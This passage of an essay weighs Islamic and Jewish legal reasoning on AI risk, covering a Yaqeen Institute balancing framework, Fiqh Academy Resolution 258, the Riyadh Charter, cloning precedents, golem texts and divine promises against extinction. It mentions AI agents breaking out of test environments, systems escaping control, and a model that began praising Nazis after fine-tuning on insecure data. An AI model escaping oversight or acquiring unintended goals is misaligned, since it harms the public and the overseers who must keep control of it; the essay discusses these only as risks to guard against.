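In a paper published for the Yaqeen Institute in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, AbuTaleb and colleagues propose judging AI by *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. This method does not apply to acts that the law clearly prohibits, and they warn people without legal training not to draw rulings from it on their own.

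Some scholars distinguish three kinds of balancing. The first is between benefits. A school that can afford only one project may have to choose between AI tutoring and software that helps to preserve Arabic. The second is between harms. The Prophet left the Kaaba as it stood, though its original foundations were preferable, because rebuilding it might have shaken the faith of recent converts. Facial recognition poses a similar choice, since banning it could hamper the search for missing children, but allowing it risks abuses such as China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Most uses of AI call for the third kind, in which the benefits and harms are inseparable, as with wine and gambling in the Qur'an.

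To weigh benefit and harm properly, jurists must know the purposes and maxims of the law, check that the new case really falls under the old category, understand the facts, consider the consequences, and decide what takes priority. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that each condition has classical roots but that the set of five is modern. Under the second condition, they list features of AI that might call for new legal treatment, including how independently it makes decisions, how predictable it is, and whether it produces outputs that its programmers did not intend and could not foresee. The last feature comes close to the second step of the catastrophic-risk argument. But when they discuss liability, they classify AI as merely a sophisticated tool, and these features no longer affect the result.

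Their worked example is whether AI may issue fatwas. The benefits are access for Muslims who live far from any scholar, faster research, and consistent answers on settled questions. They weigh these against AI's poor grasp of context, its lack of spiritual insight, the biases in its training data, and the damage to scholarly authority. They rank easier access as a refinement and the integrity of religious guidance as a necessity, so they conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits. They would forbid AI to issue fatwas on its own. Scholars could still use it for research, and teachers could use it for established rulings if scholars review the content.

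One could dispute the ranking. AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves say that many Muslims in minority communities would otherwise have no guidance at all, which sounds more like a need than a refinement. Calling it a refinement makes the case look easier than it is.

They also say that blocking the means would justify the ban even if engineers could prevent major errors, because people might gradually stop turning to living scholars. The evidence for this future harm is weaker than the evidence that AI agents break out of their test environments. If a gradual loss of scholarly authority justifies forbidding AI fatwas, a jurist could restrict highly independent agents by the same reasoning.

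AbuTaleb and colleagues rank "definite harms" ahead of "speculative benefits". This rule counts against a company that exposes people to known dangers in the hope of finding cures. It doesn't cover the usual argument over catastrophic AI, in which some of the benefits already exist and the worst harm is uncertain. They go a little further in their conclusion, where they say restraint is necessary if harm is "credible and far-reaching". An AI catastrophe would certainly be far-reaching, so whether their conclusion applies depends on whether the harm is credible.

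They never discuss loss of control as a danger in its own right. They mention that even the creators of large models cannot fully explain the models' answers, that falling costs make unsafe systems harder to contain, and that autonomous weapons raise questions about "the boundaries of control". They also report that a model began to praise Nazis after researchers trained it further on insecure data. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, so it is evidence for the second step, but they present it as a problem of privacy and security.

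Their argument about timing does apply to the later steps. They write that Muslim scholars were slow to judge social media, and that people had already formed habits by the time guidance came. Once a technology is entrenched, its harms are much harder to undo. They conclude that scholars should judge a technology while people are still designing it. That is also the only time anyone could act on a fatwa about a system that might escape.

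### Resolution 258 and the Riyadh Charter

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up AI at its session in Doha in May 2025. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body, reported that members would review 33 research papers on the subject (ICESCO, 2025). ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions.

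The resulting text, Resolution 258, takes up less than a page. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy rules that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of AI must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
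5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, documented and transparent.

Besides the study of AI's legal personality, the Academy recommends specialised symposiums on the technology and its ethics.

The resolution does not mention loss of control. The fifth condition comes closest, since a system that endangered all of humanity would break it. But the Academy does not say how likely a threat must be to count. If any possible threat counts, the condition forbids most powerful systems, and if only a proven threat counts, it forbids a catastrophic system too late. The first condition has a similar gap, because nobody knows a system's outcomes when its makers begin to train it. Al-Shatibi's four classes would have supplied a standard of likelihood for both conditions.

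A plausible defense of the silence is that a short resolution states principles and leaves the details to later rulings, especially as the Academy called for more symposiums. But the resolution also mentions insults to religious symbols, so it was not limited to the gravest harms.

The Academy says it had reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which ICESCO and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority launched in September 2024 (ICESCO and SDAIA, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, 2026, abstract). All 53 ICESCO member states approved the charter in March 2025 (Arab News, *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI*, 2025). ICESCO reports that scholars at Doha wanted to include it in the session's final recommendations, but neither recommendation in Resolution 258 mentions it. In December 2025 ICESCO and the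 Saudi authority signed an agreement to put the charter into effect, which ICESCO described as a step towards a unified ethical framework for its member states.

AlMalik said that ICESCO drafted its own charter because existing international ones did not take account of Islamic values. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a summary for education ministers, lists three overarching principles: relevance, resilience and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm. Other principles cover the design of systems, the conduct of the people who build and use them, and governance, including human control over AI systems and compensation for the harm they cause.

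The charter goes further than Resolution 258 because it supports human control and precaution, which the third and fourth steps of the catastrophic-risk argument call for. But its recommendations are for training programmes, digital literacy, research networks, better forecasting and an annual conference of ministers, and none would require a developer to show that a system is under control before running it. ICESCO also insists that the charter does not attempt to infringe academic, industrial or commercial liberties. Much of the charter's purpose is to help Muslim countries catch up, after projections that the Islamic world would receive only 2% of AI's benefits by 2030.

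### Can the purposes of the law justify anything?

Critics of this reasoning say a clever jurist can connect almost any policy to one of the five interests. Al-Ghazali himself warned that anyone who relies on a benefit that does not come from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example or consensus has made himself a legislator. Two centuries later, the Hanbali scholar Najm al-Din al-Tufi (d. 1316) argued from the "no harm" hadith that in worldly dealings benefit should prevail over a conflicting text, the result al-Ghazali feared. Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, has described some modern theories of public benefit as religious utilitarianism.

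The human-shield case shows how this can happen. Al-Ghazali had confined the rule to cases where the whole community faced destruction. In the 2000s Abu Yahya al-Libi, a writer for al-Qaeda, used it to excuse bombings that killed Muslim bystanders, arguing that modern warfare called for looser conditions than the classical ones.

Defenders reply that the abuse came from dropping the conditions. Chadziq (2024), in *Telaah Kitab al-Mustashfa*, explains that al-Ghazali accepted an argument from benefit only if it agreed with the purposes of the law and contradicted neither a text nor a consensus, which is why scholars say that he did not treat it as an independent proof. The Tunisian scholar Muhammad al-Tahir ibn Ashur (d. 1973) did more than anyone to revive the theory in modern times. His *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shari'ah* sets out a method that, according to its foreword, lies between a literalism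 that ignores the reasons for rulings and a rationalism that ignores Muslims' religious identity. Al-Ghazali's refusal to sacrifice the ship's passenger is good evidence that the method can forbid what a simple count of lives would permit.

This reply is sound where there are texts to contradict, but it helps less with AI. No texts deal with AI directly, so the rule against contradicting them seldom excludes a position. Suppose a company wants to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Two jurists could both reason from the five interests and disagree. One could approve because the model will spread knowledge and free Muslim countries from dependence on American firms, which protects intellect and property. The other could object that nobody can recall a model after its release, which endangers life.

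Al-Ghazali's grades and the degree of proof still set limits. Life outranks convenience, and a society can survive the hardship of depending on foreign software, so the second jurist has the stronger case if the danger is real. To show that it is, he must estimate its likelihood and defend the estimate with evidence from engineers. Neither the Academy nor ICESCO requires a developer to produce such an estimate.

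## Cloning and assisted reproduction as precedents

Within living memory, jurists in both traditions have had to rule on new ways of creating living beings. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm meet in a laboratory dish, was born in Britain in 1978. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg emptied of its own nucleus. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, but many people expected human clones within ten years. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy banned human cloning outright within five months of the announcement, whereas in 2025 it permitted AI subject to six conditions.

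### Two rabbis before an American commission

President Clinton gave a panel of experts ninety days to advise him on cloning. On 14 March 1997 the panel heard from two rabbis: Elliot Dorff, a Conservative philosopher from Los Angeles, and Moshe Tendler, an Orthodox Talmudist who also taught biology at Yeshiva University.

In the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's (1997) hearing transcript, Dorff calls technology morally neutral and says its uses make it good or bad. He thinks cloning to cure disease or overcome infertility would be good, but destroying a clone after taking its organs would be bad. He describes human beings as God's partners in creation and asks at what point a partner starts to play God. To show how often people misjudge that point, he recalls an 1850s cartoon with Satan in the steam of a locomotive, because travelling faster than twenty miles an hour seemed like a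 pact with the devil.

Dorff also mentions failed clones that might become monsters, ruin the ecosystem and "come out of our control". He calls such scenarios fantasies, but thinks people should at least discuss them. In a later book he went further and worried that human creativity might turn against people and endanger their existence.

He still recommended allowing human cloning under restrictions. He said that if it were not allowed, it would happen anyway, without restrictions. He wanted laws, professional standards, hospital committees that include members of the public, and cooperation with other countries.

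Tendler appealed to the grant of dominion, and *Religious Perspectives*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's final report, quotes him on a "positive commandment" to master the world. According to The NIH Catalyst (1997), he urged the panel not to recommend a ban on cloning research, and pointed out that governments had at times both blocked useful medical research and encouraged doctors to take part in atrocities. He also reportedly said he would clone a sterile man who was the last survivor of a family murdered in the Holocaust.

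The commission recommended that Congress pass a law against creating a child by cloning. The law would have lapsed after three to five years unless renewed, but Congress never passed it.

### What the golem could settle

Bleich (1998), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, examined the golem texts for the rabbis' attitude to making life. The Talmud contains no criticism of Hanina and Oshaya for making a calf or of Rava for making a silent man, so Bleich infers that making a living thing without sexual reproduction is not wrong in itself. He reads Samuel Edels's comment on speech and the soul as implying that Zeira would have let the man live if Rava had given him a soul.

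Bleich also quotes a darker version of the Ben Sira legend, in which Jeremiah and his son Sira make a man who uses a knife to scrape the first letter from the word "truth" on his own forehead. The man warns them that people will now say there is no God in the world but them. Jeremiah concludes that one should study these matters to understand the Creator's power, "but not in order to do" them. This rule clearly separates research from its application, though Bleich notes that no authoritative halakhic source repeats the worry behind it.

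The most useful text for judging dangerous machines is by Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin (1823–1900), who said that its argument came to him in a dream. He held that golems keep growing, as Elijah of Chelm's did. He thought Hanina and Oshaya made their calf on the eve of the Sabbath because one made earlier in the week would have grown too big, and Zeira destroyed Rava's man for fear that the man would wreak havoc. The killing is therefore no evidence that the man was less than human. Zadok thought the man had reason and was human, though he had no share in the afterlife. If Zadok is right, it is permissible to destroy an artificial being because of what it is likely to become, even if it can think. But no other authority in Bleich's survey combines the two claims, and the story itself never mentions growth.

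Broyde wrote that golem stories have no relevance to a clone that a woman carries and bears, because it has a mother like anyone else. Solomon, in *Sexual issues in Jewish law*, says the same about genetically engineered children. Ohr Somayach's *Cloning #2* tries to refute people who deny that a clone has a soul by comparing it to a golem. These writers protect the clone by distinguishing it from the golem, but they also give up the golem texts as a guide to cloning. An AI system has no mother, so their reason for setting the texts aside doesn't apply to it.

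### Parentage before permission

Broyde asks who a clone's parents are before he asks whether Jewish law permits cloning. He admits that this order looks wrong, but explains that in Jewish law, whether an act is permitted often depends on its consequences. A person's standing does not depend on whether somebody sinned in producing him. If a thief clones someone from stolen cells, Broyde says, the child is fully human and bears no stigma, like a child conceived in rape.

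Bleich reaches the same result from a riddle he attributes to the Talmudist Chaim Soloveitchik, who asked why a horse is a horse. The answer is that its mother was a horse. The Mishnah likewise rules that the young of a kosher animal is kosher even if it looks like something else. For Bleich, a clone is human because it comes from human tissue, whatever it looks like or can do. He even holds that a chimpanzee clone that a woman carried and gave birth to would be human in Jewish law.

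Bleich and Broyde disagree about whether a childless man who clones himself has fulfilled the commandment to be fruitful and multiply. Bleich thinks he has not, since the commandment concerns children who come from a man and a woman. He compares cloning to adoption, which comforts a couple but does not cure their infertility. Broyde thinks the man probably has fulfilled the commandment, or has at least done something that releases him from the duty, so he regards cloning as a possible good deed for a man with no other way to have children.

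That difference matters because the child might be harmed. Bleich adopts the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey's argument that nobody may choose for another person "the hazards he must bear". The Talmud advises against marrying into a family with three cases of epilepsy or leprosy (Yevamot 64b). Bleich concedes that this ruling does not by itself extend to cloning, but believes that the sages would have disapproved of cloning for the same reason. He permits it only to save life, as when parents clone a child with leukaemia to obtain matching bone marrow. He does not permit it for infertility, even for the last survivor of a family killed in the Holocaust, the case Tendler would have allowed.

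Broyde worried more about what society would do to clones. People might use them as slaves or take their organs, so he thought a rabbi could invoke the power to ban permitted acts temporarily and prohibit cloning until the public had learned to treat clones as human beings. Israel's parliament also imposed a temporary ban in 1999, prohibiting human cloning for five years, and later renewed it.

Rabbis could also respond to doubt more gently, by allowing a practice with precautions. Moshe Feinstein permitted a married woman to conceive with donated sperm if her husband agreed, but advised using a non-Jewish donor. Some authorities feared that with a Jewish donor the child would be a *mamzer*, the child of a forbidden union, whom most Jews may not marry. Feinstein was sure they were wrong, but he still advised a method they would accept because it placed little burden on the couple and the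 child would have borne the consequences of a mistake.

### Altering God's creation

In Qur'an 4:119, Satan vows to command people to "alter God's creation". Some early commentators took this to mean castrating animals, others tattooing. Al-Tabari preferred the view that it means corrupting God's religion. According to a hadith, God curses women who tattoo, pluck their eyebrows or file gaps between their teeth for beauty and so change what he created. But the Prophet let a man who had lost his nose in battle wear one made of gold.

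Jurists who use the verse against a new technique therefore have to explain how it differs from the gold nose. Most distinguish between repairing what injury or disease has damaged and changing what was sound. Cloning a person repairs nothing, so opponents could apply the verse to it. Shi'i jurists who permit cloning commonly reply that the verse cannot cover every change, or it would forbid pruning trees.

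Nahmanides made a similar argument in his commentary on Leviticus 19:19, which forbids crossbreeding animals. He thought that a person who crossbreeds animals usurps God's role by producing a new species. Bleich replies that if this were a general principle, it would forbid engineering bacteria to make insulin for diabetics. He limits the idea to the acts the Torah names.

He supports this with a midrash in which God said "Enough!" to the world. Nevins cited a similar tradition to argue for restraint, but the commentators Bleich follows drew Akiva's lesson from it, that God left work for people to finish.

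Muslim scholars who discussed cloning in 1997 also denied that it competed with God. The Academy declared that cloning is not creation, either wholly or in part, and quoted verses in which God asks people whether they create a child from the seed they emit or he does (56:58–59). Sheikh Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah, a Shi'i jurist in Lebanon, said that the discovery happened "because God allowed it". Abdulaziz Sachedina, a scholar of Islam who testified to the American commission, suggested that cloning might be a God-given opportunity for moral training.

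The reasoning is that a scientist who clones a sheep puts a cell that God made into an egg that God made, and the lamb grows by laws that God laid down. This answers the charge of blasphemy well, but it doesn't make cloning permissible, and the Academy went on to ban human cloning.

### The ban of 1997 and its Shi'i critics

The Academy met in Jeddah in the summer of 1997 and forbade human cloning by any method that multiplies human beings. It also forbade bringing a third party into a marriage through a womb, an egg, sperm or a cell for cloning. It permitted the cloning of microbes, plants and animals within the limits of the law, and asked Muslim governments to stop foreign researchers from using their countries for experiments on people. If someone produced a clone anyway, scholars would have to work out the consequences then. The Academy thus ruled on the prohibition first and left the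 clone's status for later, the reverse of Broyde's order.

The Academy was firm about cloning because cloning threatens lineage, one of the five purposes of the law. The Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi (d. 2022) asked whether a clone would be the original person's son or his twin. Islamic law assigns inheritance, maintenance and the right to marry by kinship, so many of these rules are hard to apply to a person without a clear father. A jurist can be certain of this harm before anybody has made a clone because it follows from what cloning is, whereas the harm people fear from advanced AI has to be estimated.

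Several Shi'i authorities were more permissive. Muhammad Sa'id al-Hakim (d. 2021) of Najaf in Iraq held that no text forbids producing a person without intercourse, and that a scientist who does so works through the laws God placed in nature. He permitted this as long as nothing forbidden, such as improper touching, accompanied it. Nasir Makarim Shirazi in Qom also did not object to cloning in itself, but prohibited it because of the moral and social problems it would cause.

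Twelver jurists call the first a primary ruling, on the act itself, and the second a secondary ruling, on the act in particular circumstances. A secondary ruling lasts as long as those circumstances do. It resembles Broyde's temporary ban, although Makarim Shirazi relied on the harm cloning would do to society generally and Broyde on the harm to clones.

### Donated eggs and sperm

Sunni and Shi'i rulings differ most on whether infertile couples may use another person's egg or sperm. In 1980 Jad al-Haq, then grand mufti of Egypt, permitted IVF if the sperm was the husband's, the egg was the wife's and she carried the child, but he forbade donors. The Academy took the same position in 1986, and almost all Sunni authorities agree.

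Muslim jurists who prohibit donor sperm compare it to adultery. No forbidden intercourse takes place, so there is no punishment, but another man's seed enters the marriage and confuses the child's lineage. They also cite Qur'an 33:5, which tells people to call adopted children by their fathers' names.

In the late 1990s Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, ruled that sperm and egg donation is permissible in itself. He reasoned that adultery is a bodily act, so none occurs if no one touches or looks at what the law forbids them to. To protect lineage, he held that the child belongs to the man who gave the sperm and the woman who gave the egg and inherits from them, while the infertile spouse is in the position of an adoptive parent.

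Sunni jurists and Khamenei both accept the ban on adultery and the duty to keep lineage clear, and both cite the verse about adopted children. The Sunni jurists hold that adultery is wrong partly because it mixes lineage, so they also prohibit anything else that does. Khamenei limits the prohibition to the act itself and records the true parents. The Twelvers' rejection of analogy only partly explains this difference, because other Twelver authorities, including Ali al-Sistani in Najaf, forbid donor sperm.

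Opinions on AI could divide in the same way. If the wrong in releasing a dangerous system is the developer's conduct, a careful developer whose system escapes may be blameless. His care matters less if the wrong is the danger to other people.

### Whether the bans held

Most of the early resistance to IVF faded. Eliezer Waldenberg opposed IVF and denied that it makes the sperm donor a father, but Broyde reports that by the time Dolly was born, nearly all contemporary authorities allowed married couples to use it. Lipschutz (1999), in *To clone or not to clone*, notes the same change in Western society, which first condemned artificial insemination, IVF and surrogacy and later welcomed them. Bleich quotes two fertility experts who predicted this change in the 1960s, saying that reactions to a new method start with "horrified negation" and end in slow but steady acceptance.

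Rulings could also become stricter. In 1984 a second body of jurists, the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca, allowed a man's second wife to carry an embryo from him and his first wife, but it withdrew the permission a year later. The Sunni ban on donors remains law in most Sunni countries. But Marcia Inhorn, an anthropologist who interviewed infertile couples in the Middle East, found that some Sunnis went to clinics in Lebanon that relied on Khamenei's fatwa. A 2003 Iranian law lets married couples donate embryos to other couples but does not mention donor sperm.

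The ban on human cloning has held best. At the end of 2002, a company called Clonaid claimed to have produced the first cloned babies, but JTA's *Jewish law doesnt ban cloning but experts warn its still not kosher* calls the claim unsubstantiated, and nobody has proved that a human has been cloned since. Permitted uses of cloning went ahead. Iranian scientists cloned a sheep in 2006, scientists in Dubai cloned a camel in 2009, and in 2013 an American team obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, the kind of research Bleich had called entirely beneficial.

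Bleich wrote that, in the usual course of events, "that which can be done will be done". A biologist he quotes was absolutely certain that people would clone humans, and others expected fertility clinics to offer cloning within five to ten years. They were wrong, but it isn't clear that religious rulings did much to prevent it. Cloning was dangerous for the child, many countries banned it, and couples had other treatments. IVF, by contrast, spread because it worked and many people wanted it.

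### From clones to AI

Direct comparisons between cloning and AI by jurists are hard to find. An undated class sheet on Sefaria comes close. It begins with computers that beat champions at chess and Go, and uses Bleich's article on cloning to ask what makes someone human. It also quotes a 2003 definition by Tendler and the biologist John Loike, who proposed that a human being in halakha must meet at least one of three conditions: having been formed in or born from a human, showing moral intelligence, or being able to have offspring with a human. A clone meets the first condition, while an AI system could meet only the second, and people disagree about what would count as showing moral intelligence.

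Broyde offers a test that seems easier to pass. The Jerusalem Talmud imagines a creature with a human body and an animal's face and says that nobody may slaughter it if it is studying Torah. Broyde infers that where birth does not settle whether a creature is human, one should look at what it does, and he says differential equations would serve as well as Torah. Software has long been able to solve differential equations. But the creature in the Talmud was born to a woman, and a jurist could refuse to apply the passage to something that has no human mother.

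The argument that making is not creating applies to AI too, since engineers work with silicon, electricity and human writing, which they did not create out of nothing. The argument answers the charge that they rival God, but it is less reassuring about AI than about cloning. A cloned sheep grows in a ewe as other sheep do and is itself a sheep, whereas a trained model belongs to no existing species, and its makers cannot tell in advance what goals it will have.

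Dorff's rule that technology is neutral until someone uses it also fits cloning better than AI. The rule assumes that people decide how a technology is used, which the second step of the catastrophic-risk argument puts in doubt for AI. Dorff was right to add that failures need discussing, and for AI they should be the main subject of discussion.

Cloning and artificial agents also differ in who is at risk. A clone would be a helpless baby, and the rabbis wanted to protect it from its makers and from society. Even a badly damaged clone could not threaten everyone. Ramsey's principle still applies to the risk to the public, because a developer who trains a dangerous system chooses hazards for people who never agreed to them. If the system might have experiences, the principle applies to it too.

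Bleich's closing advice on cloning is the easiest part of his argument to apply to AI. The Talmud tells of a rabbi who freed his slave to complete a quorum. Azulai, an eighteenth-century scholar, says piety kept the rabbi from making a golem instead. Bleich adds that many scholars disapproved of practical kabbalah because the procedure might go wrong, someone might use it for ignoble ends, or the knowledge might reach unworthy people. He has the same fears about human cloning and calls for similar restraint. He also denies that the command to fill the earth and conquer it permits tampering with nature in ways that lead to social upheaval, and concludes that society has a right and a duty to regulate such experiments. Because AI could cause much greater upheaval, anyone who accepts that limit for cloning would find it hard to reject for AI.

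A temporary ban needs less proof than a permanent one, and a rabbi or mufti could follow Broyde's model and write a ban on AI that lasts until developers can show that they control what they train. Maintaining the ban would be harder than writing it. Dorff thought human cloning would happen whatever the law said. No one has been proved to have cloned a person in the almost thirty years since, but few companies stood to profit from cloned babies, while AI is already a large industry.

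## Whether humanity can be destroyed: promise, providence and precaution

Cloning a baby could not threaten the human race, so the scholars who ruled on cloning did not have to ask whether God would let it die out. The fourth step of the catastrophic-risk argument, that the harm may be universal and irreversible, raises that question. Many Jews and Muslims would answer that God has promised not to. If they are right, the fourth step is false, whatever we discover about AI.

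### The promise after the Flood

In Genesis 6:11–17, which Sefaria's *Red Pill Parshas Noach2* gives in English, God sees that human lawlessness fills the earth and decides to put an end to all flesh. After the Flood he makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every living creature, promising that a flood will never again destroy all flesh (9:11). The rainbow is the sign of this covenant.

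Taken literally, this rules out only destruction by water, but a story in the Talmud gives it a wider meaning (Zevachim 116a). The noise of God giving the Torah at Sinai frightens the kings of the world, who ask the pagan prophet Balaam whether another flood is coming. Balaam says God has sworn not to bring one. They ask whether God might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh.

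Isaiah 45:18 adds that God did not create the earth as a waste but formed it for people to live in. In Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah 4a:11-14*, Rav Hinnana bar Pappa explains a verse of Isaiah by saying that God swore not to destroy the Jewish people. If the Jewish people must survive, humanity cannot die out.

### The Hour

Muslims call the end of the world the Hour. In the Qur'an, people ask Muhammad when it will come, and God tells him to answer that only his Lord knows, and that it will come suddenly (7:187). According to the hadith, certain events must happen first, including the appearance of a false messiah, the return of Jesus and the rising of the sun in the west.

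Other hadith concern the Muslim community. In one from Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's collection, Muhammad asks God not to let a general famine destroy his community or an outside enemy exterminate it, and God grants both requests. In another, Muhammad says that a group of his followers will hold to the truth until God's command comes.

A believer can build a valid argument from these texts. God keeps his promises, and they require people to be alive when the promised events occur, so no machine can kill everyone before then. Someone who argues this way can accept the first three steps and deny only the fourth. But people who call for expensive precautions usually justify them by how bad human extinction would be. If extinction is ruled out, AI is like other dangerous technologies, whose accidents leave survivors.

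Torres (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that Christian and Islamic doctrine rules out human extinction because souls are immortal and people end in heaven or hell. Torres also cites a 2014 study in the United Kingdom, in which Christians and Muslims felt little urgency about climate change because they believed in an afterlife and divine intervention. The Muslims in the study thought God had commanded them to look after the environment, but they too trusted him to ensure their welfare in the end.

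The study is evidence that the objection affects what people do. The claim about doctrine is too strong, because an immortal soul does not keep anyone's body alive. According to the Qur'an, everyone on the earth will perish (55:26), and when the trumpet sounds, all in the heavens and the earth will fall dead except those God spares (39:68). Muslims who raise the objection are therefore denying that human beings could cause this before the time God has set.

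### What the promises leave open

Eight people survived the Flood, and God carried on with his plans. A disaster that left a few thousand people alive would break none of these promises, nor would a permanent loss of control that killed nobody. The catastrophic-risk argument covers harm to most of humanity as well as all of it. God's oath to the Jewish people did not prevent the murder of six million of them. Porush (2026), in *Noah's Ark and the Tower of Babel*, an essay defending technological optimism, calls the confusion of languages at Babel a second flood, which destroyed people's ability to work together. On that reading, a disaster struck all of humanity a few generations after the rainbow.

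The covenant with Noah limits only what God will do. In Genesis 6 the same Hebrew verb describes people corrupting the earth and God destroying it. God uses it again in 9:11 when he promises that no flood will destroy the earth, but he makes no such promise about what people might do. In the Talmud, Pharaoh's advisers misjudge the limits of God's promise (Sotah 11a). They expect God to punish them in kind, so they choose to drown the Hebrew boys because he has sworn not to bring another flood. One answer is that God would not flood the world but could flood a single nation. Another is that God would not bring the flood to them, but they would come and fall into it, as the Egyptians did at the sea.

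The Muslim promise has a similar exception, since God protects the community from outside enemies only "until some of them destroy others". In a related hadith, Muhammad asks God not to let his people die by famine or drowning, or turn their violence on each other, and God refuses the last request. A runaway AI could fairly be considered an outside enemy rather than a Muslim faction. In that case the promise would mean that some Muslims survive, but it would not cover anyone else.

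The most direct reply is God's warning to Adam in the midrash about the Garden of Eden. If Adam destroys the world, "there will be no one else to set it right after you" (Sefaria's translation, *Midrash Ecclesiastes Rabbah 7:13*). The warning would be pointless if God had promised always to step in. Shalom Hartman Institute's *The Natural World Threatened by Human Destruction* reads it as an urgent call for restraint.

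The midrash continues with a parable about a pregnant woman in prison, who gives birth and raises her son there, then dies. When the king passes by, the boy asks what crime he has committed, and the king answers that the boy is there for his mother's crime. The rabbis use the parable to explain why Moses must die for Adam's sin, but it also fits people who inherit a ruined world. Both this midrash and Balaam's assurance to the kings are aggadah, so Jews need not take either literally.

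Some rabbis expected the world to end, or at least to lie empty. Rav Katina says in Sanhedrin 97a that it will last six thousand years and then be desolate for one thousand. By the traditional Jewish count, the year 5787 began in September 2026.

The rabbis of the Mishnah drew a duty rather than a guarantee from Isaiah 45:18, which says that God formed the earth to be inhabited. They discuss a man who had two owners, one of whom has freed him (Gittin 4:5). Because he is half slave and half free, he can marry neither a slave nor a free woman. The school of Shammai cites the verse as a reason for the court to make the remaining owner free him, so that he can have children. The school of Hillel, which had disagreed, accepts this.

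### Trust and the untied camel

Rabbi Yannai taught that a person should not stand in a dangerous place and count on a miracle, because the miracle may not come, and if it does, it will use up some of that person's merits (Shabbat 32a). He inspected a ferry before crossing on it. But Yannai was speaking of miracles that God had not promised, so someone who relies on the covenant with Noah could say that the rule doesn't apply.

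The prophet Samuel had a stronger assurance than the ferry passengers, because God himself sent him to anoint David as king. Samuel still answered that Saul would kill him if he heard of it, and God told him to take a heifer and say he had come to sacrifice (1 Samuel 16:2). The Talmud infers from this that even people on their way to fulfil a commandment must be careful where harm is common (Pesachim 8b).

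In the book of Esther, Mordecai is certain that the Jews will survive, and still asks the queen to risk her life for them. He tells her that if she keeps silent, relief will come from somewhere else, but she and her father's house will perish (Esther 4:14). His argument works because a promise about the outcome does not specify who will bring it about. God may keep his promise through people who take precautions, in which case the promise gives nobody a reason to stop taking them.

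The same lesson appears in a short hadith. A man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. "Tie it and trust," he answers. Al-Tirmidhi, who recorded the hadith, noted that an earlier critic rejected this chain of transmission, but other scholars accept the saying based on a different chain.

The story of Umar and the plague has much stronger support, since both al-Bukhari and Muslim include it. Around 639 the caliph Umar was travelling to Syria when he heard of a plague there. His advisers disagreed, but he then consulted the elders of Quraysh, the Prophet's tribe, who all told him to turn back. Abu Ubayda, his commander in Syria, asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar said that he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree. He added that if Abu Ubayda had camels in a valley with one green slope and one bare one,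 he would be grazing them by God's decree on either slope.

Umar made his decision before he knew of any text on the question. Another companion reported afterwards that the Prophet had instructed people not to enter a land where there is plague, and not to flee one where it has broken out. Abu Ubayda stayed in Syria and died of the plague.

Qur'an 2:195 also warns believers not to throw themselves into destruction by their own hands, and jurists apply it widely to danger. The verse begins with a command to spend in God's cause. When people quoted it against a soldier who charged alone into the Byzantine ranks, the Prophet's companion Abu Ayyub corrected them, saying that God had revealed it about Muslims in Medina who wanted to stop fighting and look after their property. On his account, a community destroys itself by neglecting its common defence, so the verse supports spending on protection,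 but it can also support buying weapons.

In his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali reconciles trust in God with precaution. He sorts means by whether their effect is certain, probable or imagined. In his view, a hungry person who refuses to reach for food because he is waiting for God to fill him without it is mad rather than pious. So is someone who sleeps in the path of a flood, under a leaning wall or where lions roam. Doctors' remedies are probable means, and people may use them without lacking trust. Only imagined means, such as charms, conflict with trust.

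A Muslim who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary could class precautions against it with charms. He would then need to show that the evidence for the danger is worthless, and the appeal to trust in God would add nothing to his argument.

In one hadith, Muhammad says that if the Hour arrives while one of you is holding a palm shoot, and he can plant it first, he should. Yohanan ben Zakkai, a first-century rabbi, gives similar advice to someone who is planting when he hears that the Messiah has come. Both sayings imply that people who think the end is near, or that disaster is inevitable, still have work to do. An AI developer might also cite the hadith to defend his own work, but the hadith is about planting a tree, which doesn't endanger anyone.

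Goldschmidt's essay *The creeping dangers of AI* shows that precaution and trust in providence can go together. Goldschmidt, the president of the Conference of European Rabbis, describes governments "waking up to the urgency of regulation" and also passes on the Hasidic masters' advice to have faith that the world is developing for the good.

### What rabbis wrote about the bomb

Neither tradition had an old law against killing everyone, since nobody could have done it before nuclear weapons. The nearest thing is a teaching they share, which *The Sin of Cosmocide* (Cole 2024) discusses. According to the Mishnah, whoever destroys one life has, as it were, destroyed a whole world (Sanhedrin 4:5). Qur'an 5:32 refers to this as something God decreed for the Children of Israel. Both texts use the destruction of humanity to show how grave a single murder is.

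Landes's *Confronting Omnicide* (1991) collects essays on weapons of mass destruction by fifteen Jewish thinkers, including Orthodox, Conservative and Reform scholars. If the covenant with Noah ruled out omnicide, the killing of everyone, there would have been little for them to discuss. One contributor, the biblical scholar Jon Levenson, had argued in 1988 that in the Hebrew Bible chaos survives the creation, and that the world is safe only while God holds it back.

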